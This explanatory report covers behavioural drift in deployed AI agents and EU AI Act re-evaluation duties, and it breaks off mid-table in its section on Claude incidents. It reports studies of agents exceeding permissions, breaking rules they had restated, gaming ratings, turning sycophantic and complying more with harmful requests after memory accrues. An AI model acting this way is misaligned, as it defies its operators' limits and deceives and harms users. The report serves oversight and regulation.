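# Behavioural drift in deployed AI agents and the legal duty to re-evaluate them

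## What are behavioural drift and re-evaluation duties?

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how a deployed AI system behaves, compared with its behaviour at its last assessment, that nobody designed or tested. A re-evaluation duty is a legal duty to test or assess a system again after its release. Many laws allow a company to sell a risky product only once it has passed an assessment, which describes the product as it was at the time. This approach suits AI agents less well than it suits products like toasters. In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, and the agent can handle the same request differently a few months after release. Legislators therefore have to decide which later changes require a new assessment, and whether these can include changes that nobody made on purpose.

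### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, the software around the model that includes its instructions, tools and memory and the loop that runs them. In each round, the scaffold sends the model the instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to search a database or send an email. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back, until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold stops it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats this use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. The paper says an agent also plans, works through intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one,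 and adjusts its plan to the results.

Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information they store in one session and read in later ones. Storing it does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The memory is usually text in a file or database, and the agent writes much of it. Two copies of an agent sold to different customers on the same day may therefore be working from quite different notes six months later.

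Suppose an agent screens job applications. It compares each CV with the job requirements, then either rejects the applicant or passes the application to a recruiter. Between sessions it keeps notes, which might cover which foreign degrees match local ones or what recruiters thought of earlier candidates. When its maker assessed it, the agent wrongly rejected 2% of qualified applicants. Six months later the rate is 3%, although there has been no new release. For an employer with 1,000 qualified applicants, the agent now wrongly rejects 30 instead of 20. Recruitment agents on the market can do more than this. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that rank candidates, book interviews, draft rejection emails and hold the first screening chat.

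### Drift, updates and ordinary variation

An update is a deliberate, dated change to a deployed system's model, instructions, tools or safeguards. Drift is a change in the system's behaviour, which an update can cause when it has lasting side effects that nobody planned or tested. Not everyone affected by an update hears of it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems with methods from psychology, warns that a model's behaviour may shift while its public name stays the same. An employer therefore cannot infer from a familiar product name that nothing has changed, and the agent's maker may have the same problem with the model its supplier provides.

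Run-to-run variation occurs even when nothing has changed. Most deployed models pick each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, and one different word early on can lead to a different tool request and then to a different decision. The same CV, sent twice to the same agent on the same afternoon, may pass once and fail once. Chance also enters through the choice of test cases. If the maker measured the error rate on 100 qualified applicants each time, a rise from 2% to 3% is a difference of one person. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes running a system repeatedly on one task with the same model version, configuration, tools and starting memory. Differences among such runs cannot come from a changed part, so they give an idea of how much the system varies by itself.

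The 3% would be evidence of drift if the increase turned out to be real and lasting. Drift can occur without a new release. *Agent Drift* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that work together over long periods, stresses that it occurs without any change to a model's parameters. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one possible route, in which an agent's stored knowledge becomes less accurate as the agent repeatedly summarises its own notes.

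All of this requires a baseline, the recorded behaviour of the system at its last assessment. In the example, the baseline is only an overall error rate of 2%, which doesn't show which applicants the errors affect. That rate could stay at 2% for years while the agent's mistakes shifted from applicants with unusual CVs to applicants over fifty, and nobody comparing the totals would notice. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider must also be able to replay which tools the agent chose and how its memory changed. Otherwise, they argue, "drift and variance become indistinguishable", and the provider cannot tell whether the system is still the one that passed its assessment.

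### How product-safety law works

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to apply pre-release assessment to AI, and it is modelled on the law on physical goods. Nannini and colleagues place it within the New Legislative Framework, which underlies more than 70 EU regulations and directives on products from toys to pressure vessels. Earlier EU laws on goods spelled out every technical detail. Since 1985, as the testing body SIQ recounts in *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), legislators have set only "essential requirements" and left the detail to European standards.

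The law first sets the requirements a product must meet, which for high-risk AI systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Standards bodies then write harmonised standards that turn those requirements into technical specifications, and authorities presume that a maker who follows the standards complies with the law. Before marketing the product, the maker carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. For some products, an independent body has to take part. The maker then affixes the CE mark and may sell the product throughout the EU. Once it is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents and order the maker to correct a dangerous product or withdraw it from sale.

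Product law has long had a rule for goods that change after sale. *The 2022 Blue Guide*, a summary of the European Commission's handbook by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, explains that if a modification is so large that the product counts as new, someone must reassess its compliance, and whoever made the modification takes on the original manufacturer's duties. The rule depends on the modification having an identifiable author and date, as a new version of a device's software does. An agent whose memory grows a little every day changes without either. Nannini and colleagues regard this mismatch between one-off changes and continuous adaptation as the deepest structural tension in the current framework, and better drafting of the older rule alone seems unlikely to remove it.

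### Who owes the duties, and for which systems

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. They count as AI systems, which *Article 3* of the Act defines broadly enough to include systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The same article divides responsibility between two main roles:

- The **provider** develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In the example this is the software company that sells the screening agent.
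- The **deployer** is an organisation or person using the system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Here it is the employer. An employer that built its own agent and put it into service under its own name would hold both roles.

Much depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it. Under Article 3, the provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements all count as evidence of that purpose, so a provider cannot call a product a hiring tool in its brochure and a general text assistant in its technical file.

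The intended purpose decides whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to uses with little or no risk. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in *Annex III*, which cover eight areas, including education, credit scoring, policing and border control.

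Annex III expressly covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications", so the screening agent is high-risk even though a recruiter can overrule it. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance page classifies a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even where recruiters make the final decision, because its rankings are a primary input to that decision. Software that only schedules interviews and tools that help applicants tailor their own CVs are not subject to the high-risk duties. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

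An agent is usually built on a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and be part of many different systems. The Act regulates the model separately from the agent. If the software company builds its agent on another firm's model, that firm owes the duties for the model and the software company owes those for the agent. A change to the model can matter under both sets of rules.

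### Duties after a change and duties all the time

Re-evaluation duties differ in what triggers them. Some are triggered by an event, and the AI Act's main example is a substantial modification. This is roughly a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a new conformity assessment when such a change occurs, but not before.

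Other duties apply for as long as the system is in use, whether or not anything has changed, and a provider can breach them just by failing to monitor the system. One is post-market monitoring, in which the provider systematically collects and reviews data on the system. Its aim under Article 3 is to find "any need to immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions".

Monitoring should detect the screening agent's 3% rate whatever caused it, and if that rate is too high, the provider must bring it down, perhaps just by clearing the agent's notes. A full reassessment costs much more, but it checks every requirement again and includes behaviour that nobody had thought to monitor. Whether the provider must carry one out because of the extra percentage point depends on whether a rise that nobody caused counts as a "change to an AI system".

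The duties can also trigger each other. For example, if the provider responds to the monitoring data by rewriting the agent's instructions, that update might be large enough to require a new assessment, even though the drift that prompted it was not.

### The AI Act's timetable

As of December 2026, most of the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The main dates now run as follows, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

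| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins for general-purpose models, bans and transparency rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply |

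In the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators attributed the delay to late standards and late preparation by national governments, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Most of the standards are still missing. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans, which leaves providers three months to use them before the first high-risk duties begin.

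Since August the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, demand access to the models for evaluation, and require providers to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these powers as a fallback for when technical talks with providers fail. The model inside a job-screening agent may therefore already be under active supervision, even though the high-risk rules for the agent itself do not apply for another year.

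The duties also depend on when the agent first goes on sale. If the provider first sells the screening agent in January 2028, it must complete the conformity assessment beforehand, with the 2% error rate on file, and the high-risk duties apply in full when the rate reaches 3% that July. If the agent went on sale in January 2027, the high-risk rules in the amended Act cover it only if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On that wording, a private employer's older agent seems to remain outside the high-risk rules if its errors rise but its design stays the same.

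## How can an agent change when nobody updates it?

Most ways an agent can drift without an update involve the text that the scaffold sends to the model and leave the model's parameters (often called weights) unchanged. Much of that text comes from users or from the agent itself.

| Route | What changes | Do the parameters change? | Does the change outlast the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | The record of the task so far | No | Only if the record carries over |
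| Persistent memory | Stored notes | No | Yes |
| Self-written tools and routines | Code and procedures in the scaffold | No | Yes |
| Automatic learning | The model itself | Yes | Yes |
| Other agents | Messages and records from them | No | Only if the contact continues or the agent stores what it receives |
| New users or data | The requests | No | As long as the new requests keep coming |

Behavioural drift is lasting by definition, so the last column matters. An agent might stray late in every long task but start each new task afresh. It would have done the same on the day of its assessment, and a long enough test would have caught it. This gap in the assessment leads to drift only if something else changes, such as users giving the agent longer tasks.

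### Long tasks

The record that the scaffold sends to the model grows with every round of a task. After a few hundred rounds, the instructions are a short passage at the start of a very long text. When an agent departs from the goal in its instructions during such a task, this is called goal drift.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that argued for the opposite goal but never ordered it to switch. The main score is how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that went into stocks matching the agent's assigned goal. If that share is 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

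After 30 steps, agents with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with an emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37. A firmer instruction to pursue one goal and ignore the other almost eliminated the drift. The instruction helped less in a harder version, where the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to that goal almost perfectly even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

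To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-chasing phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone does not explain it. When they filled the record with meaningless replies instead, drift grew with the number of replies. They concluded that the models were mainly continuing the pattern in the record, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If they are right, a record of 200 rejections in a row could make a screening agent more likely to reject the next applicant.

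All four models have been superseded, and later models do much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated that test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found practically no drift over 30 steps under pressure.

Coding agents proved less steady. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12 programming jobs in a row, with one standing rule and arguments against that rule in the code comments. In one version, the rule put speed ahead of security by telling the agent to rely on a saved login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. An AI judge found no deliberate violations by GPT-5 mini at the start, but found one in every run by the ninth job. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed the same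 rule.

GPT-5 mini had moved towards more security, which an assessor might even welcome. When the rules favoured security, the models largely followed them. But Grok Code Fast 1 gave in to comments arguing against privacy and passed on user records without anonymising them. Across the study, pressure had a more consistent effect than the number of steps. The codebases were small, and the researchers describe their rules as somewhat contrived.

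Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, can show when agents fail as well as how often. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used it on a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for a bigger reward. At each of 20 steps, the agent could wait or take the smaller reward and end the run. Eight models completed 84,540 runs, of which 14,025 ended early. The paper reports a rate of 17.6%, but these counts give 16.6%. About a third of these failures came right at the start, before any drift could have occurred.

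GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku seldom gave in at any point, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B tended to give in early. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, failures rose again late in the run, which a five-step test would have missed. Telling a model to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of it giving in at any step by 8.65. The models tested are small or old, and Bogdanov and colleagues warn that the task does not represent a full deployment.

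An agent can also lose its instructions outright. When the record grows too long, many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary, and *Governance Decay* (2026) found that this can silently remove the operator's rules. Hard prohibitions, which benchmarks usually test, tended to survive, but softer rules specific to one deployment were more likely to disappear. An employer's instruction to disregard career gaps would be one such rule. The paper attributes the problem to the scaffold, since a better model helps only as far as its summaries keep the rules. A simple remedy is to store the rules separately from the text the scaffold summarises.

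An agent may restate a limit and still break it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes agents that refused a request in words, then gathered information over the following turns and carried out the request anyway. A test based only on the first answer would have recorded a refusal.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) reports the most relevant large test of models released in 2026. Each of its 648 tasks has a permitted way to finish and a tempting forbidden shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email. The researchers tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. The most capable models took a forbidden step in 43% to 61% of runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 57%. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without any violation, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable.

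Little of this is change over time, despite the name. The most common violation was collecting too much data early in the task, and each model's violation rate hardly varied when Cao and colleagues repeated the runs. An assessor running the same tasks before release would have found the same behaviour. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt the agents, and they say the rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

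### Persistent memory

Memory lets past tasks affect an agent's behaviour for longer. After a task, the model writes a short note on what happened and what worked, and the scaffold saves it. When a similar task arrives, the scaffold searches the saved notes and adds the closest matches to the text it sends the model. The notes can affect the agent for as long as they are kept.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether notes from harmless work can make an agent less safe. Their agents carried out ordinary web tasks and stored notes on what they had learned. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how many the agents carried out. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length.

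| Model | Harmful requests carried out, before | With notes | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

In the control, longer text alone had little effect, which shows that the content of the notes made the difference. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the notes left by successful work, which cover how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. When the memory also contained refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but turned down more harmless ones.

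A second experiment tested seven models on three safety benchmarks, with the agents working from a fixed set of notes. The rate of harmful actions rose in every case. On the web benchmark, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a relative increase of about 35% for each, even though Claude started from a lower rate. In tests where the agents kept adding notes, the rates rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level.

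Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, and asked it ten test questions every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60, although nobody had changed the product. According to the logs, the agent had received a high rating shortly before, after granting an unreasonable refund, and then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten questions are a small sample, but the logs point to a plausible cause.

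In another test by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B stored lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming. Afterwards it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes only as references and to decide for itself, it still carried out 13.1%, far above the original 0.6%.

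Memory can also distort routine work, which is a bigger worry for a screening agent than harmful requests. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* that stored facts about a user's personality, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, changed the settings that agents chose for their tools, even in tasks where those facts were irrelevant. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, the settings got worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored facts were neutral. Similarly, a note that one recruiter is always in a hurry might lead a screening agent to search fewer of an applicant's documents. The researchers repeatedly refined their scenarios to bring out the effect, so everyday rates are probably lower.

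Deleting the agent's notes seems to help. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe behaviour fell substantially when researchers removed a memory they had constructed to resemble a long-running agent's. However, deleting the notes also removes anything useful the agent had learned.

### Tools and routines the agent writes

Some agents save working programs as well as notes. For instance, an agent that needs to unpack an archive may write a small program to do it, which the scaffold then adds to the agent's tools. The next time, the agent reuses the program without writing or checking it again.

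An agent can act unsafely when it reuses a saved tool on a task that differs from the original one. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, each a harmless task followed by a similar one with a hidden security risk. An AI judge rated the agents' handling of the second task unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Some failures came from a faulty tool, and others occurred because the agent skipped a necessary check even though the tool was sound. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

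*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that turn past work into reusable skills. It ran 21 combinations of agent and learning method on the 2026 model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 stored unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session. Learning also made the agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a provider that measured only performance might have counted the change as an improvement. But the experiments included malicious tasks, so they are weaker evidence about agents whose users all mean well.

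Faulty routines are not always dangerous. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent that finds a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program. The agent stores the workaround and keeps using it, which prevents the agent from finding a better way.

Some systems also rearrange their own sequence of steps. Shao and colleagues let an automatic optimiser reorganise a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B over 20 rounds, solely to improve its programming results. The share of harmful requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the final arrangement, the agent wrote three answers and a selection step picked one. This looked harmless, but the selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most harmful.

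### Automatic learning from use

An agent can also drift because its model keeps training. In self-training, the system generates exercises or collects its own attempts at tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model's parameters accordingly. Someone has to turn this process on, but nobody chooses the specific changes it makes.

Shao and colleagues tested Absolute-Zero, in which a model writes its own programming problems and learns from solving them. They trained two models based on Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before self-training, but did neither afterwards.

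This damage is harder to undo than a bad memory, because there are no notes to delete. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A provider could instead restore an earlier copy of the model, if it had kept one. Most of the models studied were small research models that learned from artificial exercises, so they give only indirect evidence about a product that trains on its customers' requests.

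### Other agents

People frequently correct an agent they are talking to, but another agent may not. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had agents acting for customers negotiate with agents acting for sellers over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. They ran more than 2,500 conversations in 66 configurations, each a different combination of models, settings and instructions. An agent echoes when it drops its own role and takes on its partner's. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk as if it represented the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

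Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of deal. GPT-5's rate was between 2% and 10% in the three markets, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was between 64% and 73%. Models that reason at length before answering echoed only slightly less often than others, at 32.8% against 37.7%. On average, echoing began between the seventh and eighth turn. An AI judge identified the cases, and human reviewers agreed with it in 91% of the conversations they checked.

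A provider could easily overlook echoing, because 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those. The failure was that the deal served the wrong party's interests. Explicit warnings in the instructions did not eliminate echoing. Making each agent state its role in every message worked best, cutting the rate to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested.

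An agent may also drift after taking over another's unfinished work. Menon and colleagues gave newer models the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already strayed from its profit goal, and had them continue from step 30. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted pressure to stray when they started afresh, but they generally drifted further than the run they inherited. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. Nearly all the models recovered after a similar handover in a simulated emergency room, where they had to sort patients in a queue. The researchers suspect that this simpler task left less room for error. Still, a model that passes a test on its own may fail when it picks up a weaker model's work, which is a reason not to rely on testing each agent separately.

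Both effects last only as long as the conversation or the shared record. Lasting drift would require a lasting change in the agents a system deals with. If applicants began sending their own agents to the first screening chat, an employer's agent could behave differently from then on, although its assessment had involved only people.

### New users or data

An agent's error rate can also rise when it handles every case as before. Suppose the screening agent wrongly rejects 1% of qualified applicants with conventional CVs and 11% of those with unusual ones. If 10% of qualified applicants have unusual CVs, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If the employer starts recruiting abroad and that share rises to 20%, the error rate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The model, instructions and notes are the same, and repeating the provider's original tests would still give 2%.

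Experiments on language-model agents offer only indirect support for this route. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that GPT-4o echoed its partner in 58% of car sales but 17% of supply-chain negotiations, so moving an agent from one market to another could change its failure rate severalfold. But their study compares different settings and does not follow one agent as its users change.

### The Agent Stability Index

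*Agent Drift*, by the independent researcher Abhishek Rath, tries to express many of these changes in one number. Its Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures in four groups:

ASI = 0.30 × R + 0.25 × T + 0.25 × C + 0.20 × B

- **R, response consistency:** whether similar requests still produce similar answers and reasoning, and whether the agent's stated confidence still matches its accuracy.
- **T, tool use:** which tools the agents use, in what order and with what settings.
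- **C, coordination:** how often the agents agree, how many messages a handover takes, and whether each agent keeps to its role.
- **B, behavioural boundaries:** the length of outputs, new types of error, and how often people have to step in.

Each letter is the average of three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions provide the baseline. Rath then calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and counts a system as drifting when the index is below 0.75 in three windows in a row.

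A combined score can hide a large change in one part. If tool use falls to 0.4 while the other three groups stay at 0.9, the index is 0.775, which triggers no alarm. The coordination group also does not apply to agents that work alone, such as the screening agent.

The paper's results come from simulations, not deployed agents. All 847 workflows are modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and even the expert judgements of which answers were correct are synthetic. In these simulations, drifting systems complete 50.6% of tasks successfully, against 87.3% for stable ones, and need human intervention 0.98 times per task instead of 0.31. Detectable drift appears after a median of 73 interactions. The limitations section could mislead a hurried reader because it refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to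 18 months, but the methods section makes clear that the months are simulated too.

The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts systems into drifting and stable by their scores on an index, and human intervention is one of the index's 12 measures, so the systems classed as drifting will tend to need more intervention because of how they were sorted. The index may be useful as a list of things to record, but its figures do not show how often real agents drift.

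### Evidence from real use

Almost all the evidence for drift without an update comes from laboratory experiments. These show that notes, saved tools, self-training and other agents can change an agent's behaviour, and the experiments with controls give good reason to think that these things cause the change. The experiments don't show how often drift happens in products, where providers may limit what an agent can store and users seldom try to provoke it.

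*Springdrift* (2026) is a small exception. It reports on a single system with persistent memory that ran for 23 days, 19 of them in operation. The paper describes what the system could do and how people could use its logs to reconstruct its decisions, but it has no comparison group and describes its own evidence as limited. None of the other studies follows a commercial agent through months of ordinary work.

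Laboratory tests also tend to cover only part of the process. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that some benchmarks test an agent's memory, others its use of tools and others its responses to users. A test of the final response may not reveal why the agent stored a harmful lesson or whether a later repair worked.

The age of the models also limits the evidence. None of the models named in these studies is among the strongest available in December 2026, and results can quickly become outdated, as the improvement on the investment test shows. There is less sign of such progress with memory, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet became less safe in about the same proportion as the much older GPT-4o.

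## How do updates change behaviour in ways nobody intended?

The evidence on faulty updates is better than the evidence on drift without an update, because several AI companies have publicly explained what went wrong with theirs. These accounts cover real products with millions of users, but companies tend to write them after users complain, so they give little idea of how many side effects go unnoticed. Most of these faults ended within weeks because the company reversed the update, but they would otherwise have become lasting drift.

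### Why a deliberate change has side effects

A model uses the same parameters for every task. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, adjusts those parameters to improve one kind of answer and can change others too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but unusually clear case. While training its models to offer ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in ChatGPT's other responses.

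The habit also spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them. OpenAI suspects it reinforced the habit by using the models' own outputs as training examples. It retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor.

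Revising the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold sends with every request, can have equally wide effects. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) put 45 medical questions to a model called Steerling-8B, with and without ten worked examples of unrelated tasks such as debugging code. Although the examples contained nothing medical, they added about one cautionary phrase, such as advice to consult a professional, for every two answers. The extra caution may be welcome here, but someone adding debugging examples is unlikely to check the medical answers.

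Adding a filter can change an agent's decisions without changing the model, because it changes the model's input. Suppose the maker of the screening agent adds a privacy filter that strips health information from applications. If the filter deletes an applicant's explanation that a two-year gap was medical leave, the agent receives an application with an unexplained gap and may reject the applicant, even though the filter is working as designed.

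### The urgent-care example

Ciaperoni and colleagues also show how to test whether an update caused a change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on bad medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged prompt action. They then gave the old and new versions the same 93 prompts describing urgent medical situations and used keywords to count the answers that recommended immediate help. The count fell from 27 (29.0%) to 10 (10.8%).

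As a control, they fine-tuned another copy with the same settings on correct medical advice. Its rate rose to 36.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. The fall therefore depended on the quality of the advice, not just on fine-tuning with medical text. A separate experiment on a larger model, with creative writing as the control, produced a steeper fall.

| Model | Before | After training on bad advice | Control |
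|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 29.0% | 10.8% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 2.2% | 48.4% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count a change of more than 10 percentage points as a behavioural shift. The small model's rate fell by 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 29.0). This is strong evidence that the rate fell, but slightly weaker evidence that the true fall exceeds 10 points, because the interval includes some smaller falls.

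They also looked for the change inside the small model, which processes text in 24 successive layers. Copying the old version's internal values at layer 22 into the new version as it wrote raised the new version's rate to 22.6%, reversing about two-thirds of the drop. Copying the new version's values into the old version lowered the old version's rate to 10.8%. The values at layer 22 therefore seem to account for much of the change.

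The researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, so the example doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. Even before the update, the model gave poor medical advice, recommending immediate help in fewer than a third of urgent cases. The example is useful to providers for its method, which tests the model with identical prompts before and after the update and compares it with a control that receives a similar update with different content.

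### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI regularly updates the models in ChatGPT through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

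The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could not have revealed their combined effect.

OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it.

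OpenAI rolled out the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded from early usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

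### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the code around the model accidentally restored outdated instructions, according to the company's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then posted offensive replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

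xAI noticed the replies the next morning and experimented with the instructions to find the cause. Its statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, blames three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforced whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

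The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. In its explanation, xAI does not mention any tests before the update. A test with ordinary posts might well have missed the problem, because the worst replies depended on what users had already written.

Grok's search tool then caused a related problem. When users asked the newer Grok 4 model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts and repeated the name. These posts had resulted from outdated instructions and were still online after xAI removed those instructions. When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July that xAI had changed the instructions again.

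### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published accounts of two series of faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the serving infrastructure, the computers and software that run a model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* mainly concerns faults in the scaffold of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

| Change | Period | Effect |
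|---|---|---|
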